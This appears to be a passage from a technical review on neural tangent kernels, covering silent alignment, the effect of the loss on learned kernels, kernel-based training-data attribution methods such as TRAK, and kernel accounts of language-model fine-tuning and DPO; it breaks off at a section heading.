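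### Alignment before the loss falls

A kernel can take on its final proportions before the network's predictions have improved noticeably. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, call this silent alignment. It requires small initial weights, and they derive it for the squared loss and a two-layer linear network, f(x) = a · (Wx). The target is s β · x, where β has length 1. The inputs are whitened, meaning they have been linearly transformed so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

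The tangent kernel of this network is

(Wx) · (Wx′) + |a|² (x · x′).

While the output is close to zero, gradient flow gives

da/dt = s Wβ and dW/dt = s a βᵀ.

W therefore changes only along β. The vectors a and Wβ make each other grow exponentially, while the rest of W stays at its tiny initial size. The kernel soon approaches the proportions of

(β · x)(β · x′) + x · x′.

After that, only its scale changes. With s = 1 and an initial |a|² of 0.0001, the part of W along β has typically grown about fivefold by t = 2, but the output is only about 0.5% of the target. It reaches half the target at about t = 4.6. Smaller initial weights delay the fitting but not the alignment, so they separate the two phases further.

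Because the kernel changes at most in overall scale while the outputs change, the weights on the training examples do not depend on the new input, just as with a fixed kernel. The trained network is therefore a kernel machine in the strict sense, even though it has learned features, and it is almost exactly kernel regression with its after kernel.

Atanasov and colleagues tested this with a two-layer ReLU network on 1,000 whitened images of the digits 0 and 1. The kernel's alignment with the labels settled at about t = 50, while the loss and the kernel's scale began to change only at about t = 300. Unlike regression with the initial kernel, regression with the kernel after training closely reproduced the network's predictions on test images.

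Ordinary images are not whitened, which weakens the effect. If Σ is the correlation matrix of the inputs, W first aligns with Σβ and then has to turn towards β while the loss is falling. On CIFAR-10 images without full whitening, the after kernel matched the ReLU network less closely, though still much better than the initial kernel did.

### Why different losses start alike

The early phase should be nearly the same for the squared and logistic losses. At an output of zero and a label y of 1 or −1, the derivative of the squared loss is −y and that of the logistic loss is −y/2. This factor of two is the same for every example, so the early phase follows the same direction and only takes twice as long with the logistic loss. With ten classes, the losses differ slightly. At zero logits and labels of 1 and 0, the squared loss has a derivative of −1 for the correct class and 0 for the others,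 while cross-entropy has −0.9 and 0.1.

As in the earlier example with f(x) = a (w · x), the two runs start to differ only once the outputs have grown. The loss can affect the final kernel if the kernel is still changing direction at that point, as it is on data that are not whitened, but it has less effect if the kernel has already settled.

Deep linear networks show how large the effect can be. Atanasov and colleagues note that gradient flow keeps the weights of neighbouring layers in balance under any loss. If the initial weights are small, the tangent kernel of a network with L layers is therefore always close to a multiple of

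x · x′ + (L − 1)(r · x)(r · x′),

where r is a unit vector that ends up pointing along the network's predictor. The loss can change the proportions of this kernel only by changing r.

The alignment between two learned kernels can be close to 1 even when the choice of loss changes the predictions. For example, if two losses lead to perpendicular predictors in a two-layer network with 100 input coordinates, the alignment between their kernels on whitened inputs is 102/103, or about 0.99, because both kernels contain the term x · x′.

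### Activation kernels, tangent kernels and path kernels

Most comparisons between losses use a kernel of activations, which is easy to confuse with the kernels discussed so far:

| Kernel | What it compares for two inputs | Part of training it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Activation kernel | The activations in one layer | One moment |
| Tangent kernel | The gradients of the output with respect to all parameters | One moment; the after kernel is its value at the end |
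| Path kernel | The same gradients, with their inner products added up over training | The whole run |

The activation kernel is one ingredient of the tangent kernel. Let h(x) be the activations that enter a fully connected layer, and δ(x) the derivatives of the network's output with respect to the sums that the layer computes. The layer's weights then contribute

(δ(x) · δ(x′)) · (h(x) · h(x′))

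to the tangent kernel. For the output layer, δ is constant, so the contribution is exactly the activation kernel of the last hidden layer. For earlier layers it also depends on everything between that layer and the output. Two losses could therefore produce the same activations in an early layer and still give it a different share of the tangent kernel.

Long measured how closely the last layer's activation kernel matches the full after kernel, which is the tangent kernel of the trained network. The alignment between them stayed high for convolutional networks on digits, but dropped during training for fully connected networks and for the convolutional network on cats and dogs. A difference between activation kernels is therefore evidence that the tangent kernels differ, but it doesn't measure by how much.

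If the tangent kernel aligns while it is still tiny, the path kernel is proportional to the after kernel, because early training adds almost nothing to it. Otherwise, the path kernel also includes similarities from earlier in training that the final network no longer has.

### How the loss changes the last layers

In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (2020), Kornblith, Chen and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a convolutional network, on the ImageNet photographs with nine losses and output regularisers. They compared the networks by centred kernel alignment, the alignment of two activation kernels after subtracting the mean activations.

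Most layers were very similar whatever the loss. Consistent differences appeared only from about the 13th residual block onwards, in the last third of the network. Pairs of networks that both used ordinary cross-entropy had much more similar last layers than pairs with different losses, so random initialisation does not explain the difference.

Kornblith and colleagues also measured class separation in the last hidden layer. This is one minus the ratio of the average cosine distance between images of the same class to the average cosine distance between all images. When all classes are the same size, it equals the centred alignment between the labels and a cosine kernel of the activations.

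To test transfer, they kept the features fixed and trained a linear classifier on other datasets, including photographs of food and cars. They then repeated the test with fine-tuning, which trains the whole network on the new task. The table gives accuracies in per cent, except for class separation:

| Loss | ImageNet | Class separation | Food, fixed features | Cars, fixed features | Fine-tuned, average of 8 datasets |
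|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.0 | 0.349 | 74.6 | 60.3 | 86.2 |
| Cross-entropy with label smoothing | 77.6 | 0.420 | 72.7 | 54.8 | 86.3 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 0.641 | 62.0 | 36.7 | 85.1 |
| Squared loss | 77.2 | 0.845 | 39.8 | 15.3 | 85.6 |

Networks trained with the squared loss and with cross-entropy were almost equally accurate on ImageNet but learned very different features. Features that separated the classes more transferred worse, probably because they discarded differences within a class that other tasks need. Fine-tuning removed most of the gap in transfer performance. Kornblith and colleagues attribute this to the differences being in the last layers, which fine-tuning changes substantially anyway.

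The settings of a single loss can matter as much as the choice of loss. Cosine softmax computes the logits from angles and divides them by a constant, the temperature. Raising the temperature from 0.01 to 0.08 increased class separation from 0.236 to 0.770 and cut the accuracy on cars from 62.9% to 25.7%. The squared loss in these experiments had two extra settings, one for the target value of the correct class and one for its weight, so the results may not hold for the plain squared loss.

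The results show that the loss changed the output weights' contribution to the tangent kernel, but not how much it changed the other layers' contributions.

These differences might disappear with longer training. Papyan and colleagues described neural collapse, a pattern that appears when training continues after the training error has reached zero. In the last hidden layer, the activations of each class converge to a single vector, and these class vectors spread out symmetrically around their mean. If two losses both led to complete collapse, the resulting centred activation kernels on the training set would be proportional. *Are All Losses Created Equal* (2022) compares losses from this perspective.

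Class separation would be 1 under complete collapse. Kornblith and colleagues measured 0.349 and 0.845 on the training images, so their networks were far from a common geometry. Under cross-entropy, class separation peaked early in training and then fell. Even if the networks had identical activations on the training set, their kernels could still differ on new inputs.

### Similar accuracy with different losses

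*Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy* (Hui and Belkin, 2020) compares the squared loss with cross-entropy on 28 tasks involving text, speech and images. The squared loss was at least as accurate on 22 of them. Many differences were small. For example, BERT, a language model, reached 90.6% with both losses on a question-answering dataset. The gap was clearer on the largest speech dataset, where one architecture got 9.8% of words wrong with the squared loss and 10.6% with cross-entropy. Cross-entropy had a significant advantage on only one image architecture.

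Equal accuracy is weak evidence that two kernels are the same, as the ImageNet results show. It is also weak evidence that the weights on the training examples are the same, since many different predictors can be equally accurate.

Two losses sometimes give the same predictor, though. Hui and Belkin cite a proof by Muthukumar and colleagues that the squared and hinge losses lead to the same classifier in certain models with many more parameters than examples. With a fixed kernel, this happens when fitting labels of 1 and −1 exactly gives each example a weight with the same sign as its label. The exact fit then also satisfies the conditions for a hard-margin SVM. The exact fit in the earlier linear example did not satisfy them, because the squared loss gave the input (3, 1) a weight of −2.

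Hui and Belkin kept the settings that earlier researchers had chosen for cross-entropy but had to raise the learning rate for the squared loss. The learning rate also affects the kernel, so it could cause networks trained this way to have different kernels, regardless of the shape of the loss.

### Reading features from the tangent kernel

An eigenvector of the tangent kernel's Gram matrix assigns a number to every input in a dataset, so it can act as a detector for some property of the inputs. In *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, Lin (2025) tested whether the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues match features that trained networks use.

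The first network had one hidden layer and learned to add two numbers a and b modulo 29. Networks solve this task with waves such as cos(2πka/29), where k is a whole number. After training, the kernel's eigenvalues formed two groups of 56 each. The eigenvectors in the first group spanned almost the same space as the waves in a and b, and those in the second matched the waves in a + b and a − b. The overlap with the waves in a + b was 26.53 out of a possible 28, compared with about 1.8 for random vectors.

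The first group of eigenvectors was already present before training, so it does not depend on the loss. The network encodes each number separately, so x · x′ is zero unless two inputs share a number in the same position, and this alone produces waves in a and b. The match with a + b developed during training and rose fastest around when the network suddenly began to generalise to new sums.

Lin found similar matches in a one-layer transformer trained on the same task. She then applied the method to Gemma-3-270M, a small language model, using 1,024 short passages from children's stories. For 13 of 14 grammatical features, such as whether the next word is a noun, the best eigenvector detected the feature better than the best principal component of the activations did. These results are correlations, and Lin did not test whether changing the network along an eigenvector changes its behaviour.

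The first network used the squared loss and the transformer used cross-entropy, but their architectures also differ, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the loss. Some of the transformer results also concern activations more than gradients. Lin shows that the tangent kernel of the transformer's output layer is the activation kernel of the layer before it.

### The missing comparison

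A limited search found no experiments from 2025 or 2026 that train the same network under different losses and compare the tangent kernels. The closest work does not answer the question. *Mathematical Foundations of Neural Tangents and Infinite-Width Networks* (2025) describes tracking the kernel after every epoch, but it uses the squared loss for regression and cross-entropy for classification, so the task changes together with the loss. It measures the size of the kernel's change, which also increases when the kernel only grows in scale. Yu and colleagues tracked the kernel under cross-entropy but did not train the same network with the squared loss.

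A direct test would train a network with each loss from the same initial parameters, using the same data and batch order, and compare the logit kernels on new inputs at equal training accuracy. It would need several learning rates for each loss, and repeated runs with a single loss to show how much the kernel varies by chance. Because alignment can stay near 1 when the predictors differ, the test should also compare predictions from the two kernels computed after training, using the same labels and fitting method so that any difference comes from the kernels.

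## Can a kernel show which training examples produced a prediction?

A kernel machine's prediction is a sum with one term per training example, so it seems to show which examples mattered. For a trained classifier, the exact path kernel of Bell and colleagues gives such a sum without approximation. If a model makes a strange mistake, one could check the examples with the largest terms for wrong labels or tampering. Data attribution is the task of scoring every training example by its importance to a given output of a trained model.

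The importance of a training example can mean at least two things. Its contribution is its term in the sum, a_i K(x, x_i). Its removal effect is the change in the output after retraining the model without it. An example's contribution and removal effect can differ, even in sign.

### Contribution and removal

Two training examples are enough to show the difference. The linear model f(x) = w · x from earlier, trained with the squared loss on (1, 0) and (3, 1), both with label 1, ended at w = (1, −2). The weights on the examples were 7 and −2, and the output at the new input (1, 1) is −1. Training again from zero without one of the examples gives:

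| Training example | Contribution to the output at (1, 1) | Output without the example | Change on removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 7 · 1 = 7 | 0.4 | +1.4 |
| (3, 1) | −2 · 4 = −8 | 1 | +2 |

Removing (1, 0) raises the output by 1.4, even though its contribution was 7, because the weight on the other example changes too. Without (1, 0) pushing the output at (3, 1) above its label, the weight on (3, 1) ends at 0.1 instead of −2, so its contribution is 0.4 instead of −8. That increase of 8.4, minus the 7 lost with (1, 0), gives the net rise of 1.4.

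The kernel in this model is fixed, so removing an example can change only the weights. In a network that learns features, removing an example changes the path the parameters take during training, and therefore changes the kernel too.

Duplicates cause a simpler mismatch. If two identical examples train a model from an output of zero to an output of 1, each contributes 0.5, but removing either one leaves the trained output at 1 because the other is enough to produce it.

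An example's contribution also depends on how one writes the sum. In the three-point regression from earlier, the point at 0 contributed −0.25 to the prediction at x = 3 when the terms were grouped by similarity, and nothing when they were grouped by label. One can also split the same training run into kernel and weights in different ways, so the most similar examples may not be those with the largest weights. The outcome of retraining does not depend on these choices, and without the point at 0 the regression still predicts 1.5.

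### A kernel model as a surrogate

One can fit a kernel machine to the finished network's features, instead of following the training run, and use it as a surrogate (a simpler model that stands in for the network). The after kernel, the tangent kernel at the end of training, is a natural choice, but for a classifier with C classes and N training examples, its Gram matrix has NC rows and NC columns. Mohamadi, Bae and Sutherland (2022), in *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, report that this matrix takes over 1.8 terabytes for CIFAR-10. They add up the logits before taking gradients, which leaves one number per pair of inputs and cuts the memory by a factor of C². Their proof that the approximation becomes accurate as width grows covers only untrained networks.

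Engel, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, use a more precise and more expensive version, the trace NTK. If g_c(x) is the gradient of the logit for class c, their kernel is

K(x, x′) = Σ_c g_c(x) · g_c(x′) / (|G(x)| |G(x′)|),

where G(x) is the list of all C gradients joined into one vector. This is a cosine, so every input has a similarity of 1 with itself. The surrogate's logit for class c is

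Σ_i W_ci K(x, x_i) + b_c,

and the attribution to example i is W_ci K(x, x_i) + b_c/N. Summed over the training set, the attributions give the surrogate's logit exactly. Engel and colleagues find W and b by minimising cross-entropy on the network's training data. The weights therefore come from a new training run on the original labels, not from the network's own run or its outputs.

Engel and colleagues measured the surrogate's faithfulness by comparing the probabilities that it and the network assigned to the correct class of each test input. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of input pairs that both models rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Across eight combinations of network and dataset, the correlation ranged from 0.70 to 0.88, so the two models ranked about 85% to 94% of pairs in the same order. The surrogate's accuracy was within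 about 2 percentage points of the network's.

The choice of kernel mattered for this agreement:

| Kernel | ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 | BERT on a grammar task |
|---|---|---|
| Trace NTK | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Trace NTK with randomly projected gradients | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Trace NTK without normalisation | 0.66 | 0.5 |
| Activation kernel of the last hidden layer | 0.63 | 0.52 |

Random projection replaces each gradient with a much shorter vector, in this case 10,240 numbers long, while roughly preserving inner products. It reduced the computation for ResNet18 from 389 hours to just over one hour.

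Engel and colleagues also tested whether the kernel could trace tampered data. They put a yellow square on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images and relabeled those images as a single target class. They then flagged a test image if at least three of its five most similar training images had the square. With the trace NTK, this method caught every tampered test image with almost no false alarms, but with the activation kernel of the last hidden layer it failed badly. The test uses only similarities, so it provides little evidence about the attributions, which also depend on the weights. The surrogate's correlation with the network was lower in this experiment, at 0.57 on the tampered images.

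Even when a kernel machine closely matches a model's outputs, its attributions may not predict the effect of removing a training example. In the two-example calculation, the kernel machine reproduces the linear model exactly, but the sign of the contribution from (1, 0) wrongly predicts the direction in which the output would change if that example were removed. Engel and colleagues did not retrain a network without the highest-scoring examples in any of their evaluations. They acknowledge that the surrogate is not guaranteed to reach its outputs in the same way as the network.

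### TRAK

One can also use the kernel model to directly estimate the effect of removing a training example, by calculating how the model's solution would change without that example. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023), short for "Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel", does this for networks trained with cross-entropy.

TRAK begins by choosing an output function. For an example z, consisting of an input and its label, let p(z) be the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The output is the log-odds of that probability:

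f(z) = log(p(z)/(1 − p(z))).

Cross-entropy, −log p, equals log(1 + exp(−f)) in terms of this output, which is the logistic loss for an example with label +1, however many classes there are. Park and colleagues then replace f with its linearisation around the final parameters θ*, which turns training into a logistic regression whose input features are the gradients ∇f(z_i; θ*). Statisticians have long had a good approximation to the effect of removing one example from a logistic regression.

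Using log p as the output, as the exact path kernel does, would not work here because the loss would then be minus the output. After linearisation, the loss would be linear in the parameters and have no minimum, so there would be no solution whose change one could calculate.

The gradients have as many entries as the network has parameters, so TRAK multiplies each by a random matrix to get a vector φ of only k numbers. With φ_i for training example i and Φ for the matrix with these vectors as rows, the score of example i for an output at z is

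τ_i(z) = φ(z) · (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ_i · (1 − p_i).

Without the inverse matrix, the score would be a projected tangent kernel multiplied by the size of a loss derivative. The inverse reduces the score along directions that many training examples share, where other examples could replace the one removed. The loss enters through the output function and through the factor 1 − p_i, which is the size of the logistic loss's derivative at f(z_i). The full formula for logistic regression has two more terms that depend on the p_i, but Park and colleagues omitted them because the terms hardly affected the results.

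TRAK reduces noise in two further steps. It averages over several networks trained on random subsets of the data to reduce chance differences between runs, which the training examples cannot explain. It then moves every score towards zero by a fixed amount and sets the smallest ones to zero, on the assumption that each prediction depends on only a few examples.

By contrast, Engel and colleagues found that attribution in their surrogates was spread over most of the training set, and they warn that showing only the top few images can mislead. Their normalisation accounts for some of this spread. The two findings also concern different quantities, since thousands of similar images can each contribute a little to a prediction even if removing any one of them has no effect.

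### Testing scores by retraining

Park and colleagues judge an attribution method by how well it predicts what the model would output after training on a different subset of the data. By this standard, a kernel sum can be useful even if it does not describe what happened in training, and whether or not the network resembles a kernel machine. The same test can compare the many ways of splitting a training run into kernel and weights, since the predictions from each can be checked against the same retrained networks.

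Their test, the linear datamodeling score, uses 100 random halves of the training set, with five networks trained on each. For a given test example, the predicted output for each half is the sum of the scores of the training examples in it, and the actual output is the average over the five networks trained on it. Spearman's rank correlation then compares the order of the 100 predictions with the order of the 100 actual outputs. It is 1 if the orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The final score is the average correlation over 2,000 test examples.

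On CIFAR-10, TRAK's predictions had a correlation of 0.355 using 100 independently trained networks, and 0.329 using 100 checkpoints from only five training runs. If predictions and outputs are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.355 means TRAK ranks about 62% of pairs of subsets correctly, compared with 50% by chance. This is modest in absolute terms, but much better than earlier methods that used similar amounts of computation. TRAK did about as well as datamodels, which fit the scores directly to the outputs of retrained networks and can require tens of thousands of training runs. On average, TRAK needed less than a hundredth of the computation.

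Removing the highest-scoring examples gave clearer effects. Park and colleagues trained CLIP, a model that matches images to captions. For each of 100 image-caption pairs, they chose 400 training examples to remove, less than 0.5% of the data. Retraining without the examples that TRAK selected lowered the cosine similarity between image and caption by 0.36, compared with 0.11 when the removed examples were the nearest neighbours in CLIP's own representation.

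They also studied facts that a small language model, mT5, had learned from a set of short texts. Keyword search was much better than TRAK at finding the texts that stated a given fact. But when they retrained the model without the texts TRAK selected, accuracy on those facts fell by 34%, compared with 10% without the texts keyword search selected and 12% without the texts that stated the fact. A text that supports an answer is therefore not always one that caused it, because a model may combine several texts, or learn from a sentence about Bulgarians that people from Korea are called Koreans.

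### Where TRAK's approximations fail

Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, compare TRAK's scores with the exact effect of removing one example and minimising the loss again. They prove that linearising the model causes an error as large as the effect itself, so the scores misstate the size of each example's effect and may also rank the examples incorrectly. The formula for leaving out one example adds almost no further error.

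Large effects can still stand out from small ones. Tong and colleagues compare an example's effect on its own prediction, which should be large, with its effect on an unrelated input. Projecting from d parameters to k numbers multiplies the large effects by about k/d but the small ones only by about √(k/d). A strong projection therefore brings them closer together. In a simulation with 200 parameters, they divided a low value of the large effects (the 5th percentile) by a high value of the small ones (the 95th percentile):

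| Quantity | Ratio |
|---|---|
| True effect of removal | 1.66 |
| After linearisation | 1.49 |
| TRAK with k = 150 | 1.42 |
| TRAK with k = 50 | 0.89 |
| TRAK with k = 20 | 0.42 |

Below 1, the two groups overlap. In practice, TRAK projects far more strongly than this, from millions of parameters to a few thousand numbers. Whether this loses the signal depends on how large the gap was before projection. The main theorems also assume fewer parameters than training examples, which excludes most of the networks people want to study.

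### Results on language models

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with about four billion parameters, on invented facts. They then checked whether attribution methods ranked the documents stating a fact above all others. TRAK found about 90% of these documents when there was one per fact, but fewer than 10% when there were 50. The rate for EK-FAC, which uses an approximation to the Hessian of the loss to estimate the effect of removing training examples, fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents in the same format as the questions reduced TRAK's rate to zero.

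Some of this decline may be correct behaviour. If 50 documents state a fact, removing one should barely change the prediction, so a method that estimates the effect of removal should give each a low score. But it should still rank them above documents about other facts, which the methods often failed to do.

Yu, Wang and colleagues trace much of the failure to the loss. A language model predicts a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the gradient of cross-entropy on each token is

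∇(−log p) = (1 − p) · ∇(−log(p/(1 − p))).

Once the model has learned a fact, it predicts the crucial token with probability p close to 1, so that token's gradient, which contains the factor 1 − p, almost vanishes. The document's score then comes mainly from tokens that the model predicts poorly, which may have nothing to do with the fact. Using the gradient of the log-odds removes the factor 1 − p. In the setting with 50 documents per fact and irrelevant documents added, this change raised the share of documents found from 1% to 35% for a simple method that takes the inner product of two gradients. When the score also counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document, the share rose to 100%.

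TRAK includes this same factor after computing its log-odds gradients, and Yu, Wang and colleagues found that TRAK worked better without it. They also retrained models on the fact-tracing benchmark that Park and colleagues had used, and the correction improved results there for all three methods tested, by up to 4.9 times.

Other methods follow the training run, as path kernels do, but account for the effect of a removal on later steps. Suppose training omits example i from step s. To first order, the loss on a new example z at the end of training changes by

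η ∇ℓ(z; θ_T) · [Π_t (I − ηH_t)] ∇ℓ(z_i; θ_s),

where the product runs over the later steps and H_t is the Hessian of the loss at step t. Each factor describes how one later step shrinks or enlarges the disturbance. A sum of contributions along the path has no such factors.

This formula assumes plain gradient descent, while most language models train with AdamW. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, derived a version for AdamW and compared both with the true effect of omitting an example from one step. The table gives Spearman correlations:

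| Model and learning rate | Formula for gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 10⁻⁴ | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, 10⁻⁵ | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Attribution can be quite accurate when the formula matches the optimiser and the steps are small. In tests on smaller networks, Deng and colleagues found that the remaining error grows with the learning rate and the number of steps taken after a training example is omitted. Omitting an example once is a smaller change than removing it from the whole run.

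Evidence about larger changes to the data is less encouraging. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of reweighting or filtering a language model's training data. The full retraining test is also hard to run on large models. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) runs it on GPT-2, a small model by current standards, with 100 subsets that each keep half the data. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) considers retraining from scratch intractable in most practical settings. It mainly uses a less compute-intensive estimate of how much the selected examples add to the probability of an output, and retrains fully only to validate that estimate.

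## Does the kernel view describe fine-tuning of language models?

Fine-tuning continues the training of a pretrained model on a smaller dataset. The tangent kernel at the start of fine-tuning is computed from the pretrained weights, so it already contains learned features. The earlier objection that a fixed kernel cannot transfer what it has learned therefore applies to a kernel fixed at random initialisation, but not to this one.

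Fine-tuning may also be lazy when pretraining was not. By Chizat and colleagues' criterion, training is more likely to be lazy when the initial error is small, as it is when the Hessian is small. A pretrained model may already nearly solve the new task, in which case its initial error is small and its parameters need to change only slightly.

### When fine-tuning should be lazy

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022). They call a task natural if the pretrained model's loss derivative on every example goes to zero as the model's width goes to infinity. If the task is natural, and the network's outputs stay finite but can still change during training, then fine-tuning becomes lazy in the infinite-width limit, and the gradients stay at their pretrained values.

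Whether a task is natural depends on how one presents it. The standard method adds a new output layer to the model, and if that layer is initialized randomly, the loss derivatives cannot vanish, however good the pretrained model is. A prompt can instead turn the task into the one the model learned in pretraining. For example, to classify a film review, one appends "It was" and a blank, then compares the model's logits for "great" and "terrible" there. A good model should give the right word the higher logit before any fine-tuning.

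Real models are far from the limit in the theorem. Malladi and colleagues measured the average loss derivative for two sizes of RoBERTa, a model pretrained to fill in blanks. On nine two-class tasks, it was between 0.25 and 0.56. For comparison, a model that gives both classes a probability of 0.5 would have a value of about 0.5. The larger model's value was clearly lower on only two or three tasks, and slightly higher on some. This is a weak test of the effect of width, because the larger model is only a third wider and is also deeper.

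### A kernel for sign-based updates

Practitioners usually fine-tune with Adam, whose effective kernel can change during training. Early in training with a small learning rate, however, Adam behaves much like a simpler rule that uses only the sign of each gradient entry:

θ_(s+1) = θ_s − η sign(∇L(θ_s)).

With one training example x_i per step, the gradient of the loss is the loss derivative g_i times ∇f(x_i). Its sign is therefore the product of the two signs, and in lazy training the output at x changes by

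−η · sign(g_i) · K(x, x_i), with K(x, x_i) = ∇f(x) · sign(∇f(x_i)).

The loss now affects the update only through the sign of its derivative. An example that the model classifies with a probability of 0.95 produces as large an update as one at 0.5, and the squared and logistic losses produce the same update whenever their derivatives have the same sign. Because the loss derivative no longer scales the steps, the theorem requires a learning rate that shrinks with it.

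This function is not symmetric, so it is not a kernel in the strict sense. For example, in the linear model f(x) = w · x, the gradient is x. Training on (3, 1) changes the output at (1, 0) in proportion to 1, while training on (1, 0) changes the output at (3, 1) in proportion to 3. Malladi and colleagues also tried a symmetric version that takes the sign of both gradients. Neither version describes training on large batches exactly, because the sign of a sum is not the sum of the signs. Malladi and colleagues cite a result by Littwin and Yang that no kernel describes Adam in general when batches are large.

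### Kernel regression against fine-tuning

Malladi and colleagues compared fine-tuning with kernel predictors on 14 language tasks, using the smaller RoBERTa, which has 125 million parameters. The kernel predictors used the pretrained model's tangent kernel and could add its original output. The table gives test accuracies in per cent for fine-tuning by stochastic gradient descent, followed by the kernel's:

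| Task | 16 examples per class | 64 per class | 512 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2: is a film review positive? | 89.0 / 88.3 | 89.7 / 89.2 | 92.0 / 91.0 |
| Subj: is a sentence subjective? | 88.5 / 88.6 | 92.9 / 91.4 | 95.4 / 93.5 |
| RTE: does one sentence follow from another? | 60.0 / 60.0 | 68.9 / 66.5 | 76.3 / 74.2 |
| MNLI: the same with a third answer, "neutral" | 59.2 / 53.0 | 68.7 / 60.4 | 78.4 / 67.4 |
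| TREC: what type of question is this? | 80.3 / 56.0 | 93.2 / 77.8 | 97.2 / 88.2 |

By the paper's count, the kernel consistently reached at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance on 12 of the 14 tasks. With more data, the gap between the two grew from 6 to 11 points on MNLI but shrank from 24 to 9 on TREC. The gap also grew with more data in several image experiments.

Compared with Adam, the sign-based kernels did about as well as the ordinary one, except on TREC with 16 examples per class. There Adam reached 79.6%, the symmetric version 58.1% and the asymmetric version 22.7%, although the asymmetric version is the one that follows from the theory. Malladi and colleagues suspect that the asymmetric version scored low because of the unusual method needed to fit it.

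Prompts made a clear difference. On SST-2 with 16 examples per class, the kernel trailed fine-tuning by less than a point with the prompt, but by 17 points (62.3% against 79.7%) with a new output layer. When the prompt kept the blank but left out the words "It was", the gap was 10 points. Malladi and colleagues also attribute the kernel's failures to prompts. The prompt for TREC was only a colon, and the one for MNLI produced ungrammatical sentences when the answer was "Maybe". However, the condition in the theorem does not clearly separate the tasks where the kernel worked from those where it failed. Before fine-tuning, the model performed close to chance on RTE, where the kernel worked, and much better than chance on MNLI, where it did not.

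A kernel can match a fine-tuned model's accuracy even if fine-tuning was not lazy, so Malladi and colleagues also tested for laziness directly. They linearised the model around its pretrained parameters, evaluated the linearisation at the fine-tuned parameters, and checked how much of the improvement remained. With 64 examples per class and Adam, the linearisation kept 93% of the improvement on SST-2 but only 35% on MNLI. They also measured how much the kernel's entries had changed. By both measures, fine-tuning was consistently lazy on 8 of the 14 tasks.

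The thresholds behind that count are generous, since the linearisation had to keep only half of the improvement and the kernel's entries could change by up to 200% on average. On SST-2, which passed easily, they changed by 39% with 16 examples per class and 66% with 64. "Roughly linear" describes these runs better than "fixed kernel".

### One update in three factors

Even if the kernel changes over a training run, the evolution equation describes a single small step. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, use the equation to work out how training on one response changes the probability of another.

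Start with a model that predicts a single token. Let z(x) be its logits and p(x) its probabilities, and let G_i be the list of loss derivatives with respect to the logits at the training example x_i. By the evolution equation, one gradient step changes the logits at x by about

−η Θ(x, x_i) G_i.

To get from logits to log-probabilities, note that log p_k is z_k minus the logarithm of Σ_j exp(z_j). If the logits change by small amounts Δz_j, log p_k changes by Δz_k − Σ_j p_j Δz_j. A token thus becomes more likely only if its logit rises by more than the probability-weighted average. In matrix form this is multiplication by A(x) = I − 1p(x)ᵀ, where 1 is a column of ones, so

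Δ log p(x) ≈ −η · A(x) · Θ(x, x_i) · G_i.

A depends only on the current prediction at x, and the tangent kernel Θ carries the influence from one input to the other. The loss appears directly only in G_i. The approximation error is of order η².

A response contains many tokens, and the probability of each depends on those before it. Ren and Sutherland therefore treat the prompt and the preceding tokens as the input for each token, and add up the effects of all the tokens in the training response. This works if the training response is given in advance.

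### Supervised and preference losses

Supervised fine-tuning uses cross-entropy loss to train a model on example responses. For each token, G is p − e_y, where e_y is the vector with 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs, each with a preferred response y₊ and a rejected response y₋ to the same prompt. It compares the model's probabilities π with those of a fixed reference model, π_ref, which is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. The loss is −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + exp(−m)) and

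m = β [log(π(y₊)/π_ref(y₊)) − log(π(y₋)/π_ref(y₋))].

This is the logistic loss applied to m, with a constant β that sets the scale. The kernel factor has the same form as before, except that there is now one term for each response:

| | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO, preferred response | DPO, rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss factor for each token | p − e_y | β(1 − σ(m)) (p − e_y) | −β(1 − σ(m)) (p − e_y) |
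| Direct effect on the token | Raises its probability | Raises its probability | Lowers its probability |
| The push fades when | The token is nearly certain | The token is nearly certain, or m is large | The token is nearly certain, or m is large |

DPO's push on a rejected token weakens only once the whole pair is well separated, however unlikely that token has already become. Like any logistic loss, DPO has no finite minimum if the model can separate every pair.

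Ren and Sutherland tracked the log-probabilities of many responses that the model did not train on during supervised fine-tuning. The log-probabilities of rephrased versions of the training response rose at first and then fell. They attribute the rise to the large kernel factor between similar responses, and the fall to this effect weakening as the model learns the training response, while probabilities still have to sum to one. The log-probability of randomly shuffled words fell throughout. The log-probability of a response to a different training question kept rising, even when it followed the wrong prompt. They suggest that this could cause a type of hallucination in which a model answers one question with phrases it learned for another.

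### Why preferred responses can become less likely

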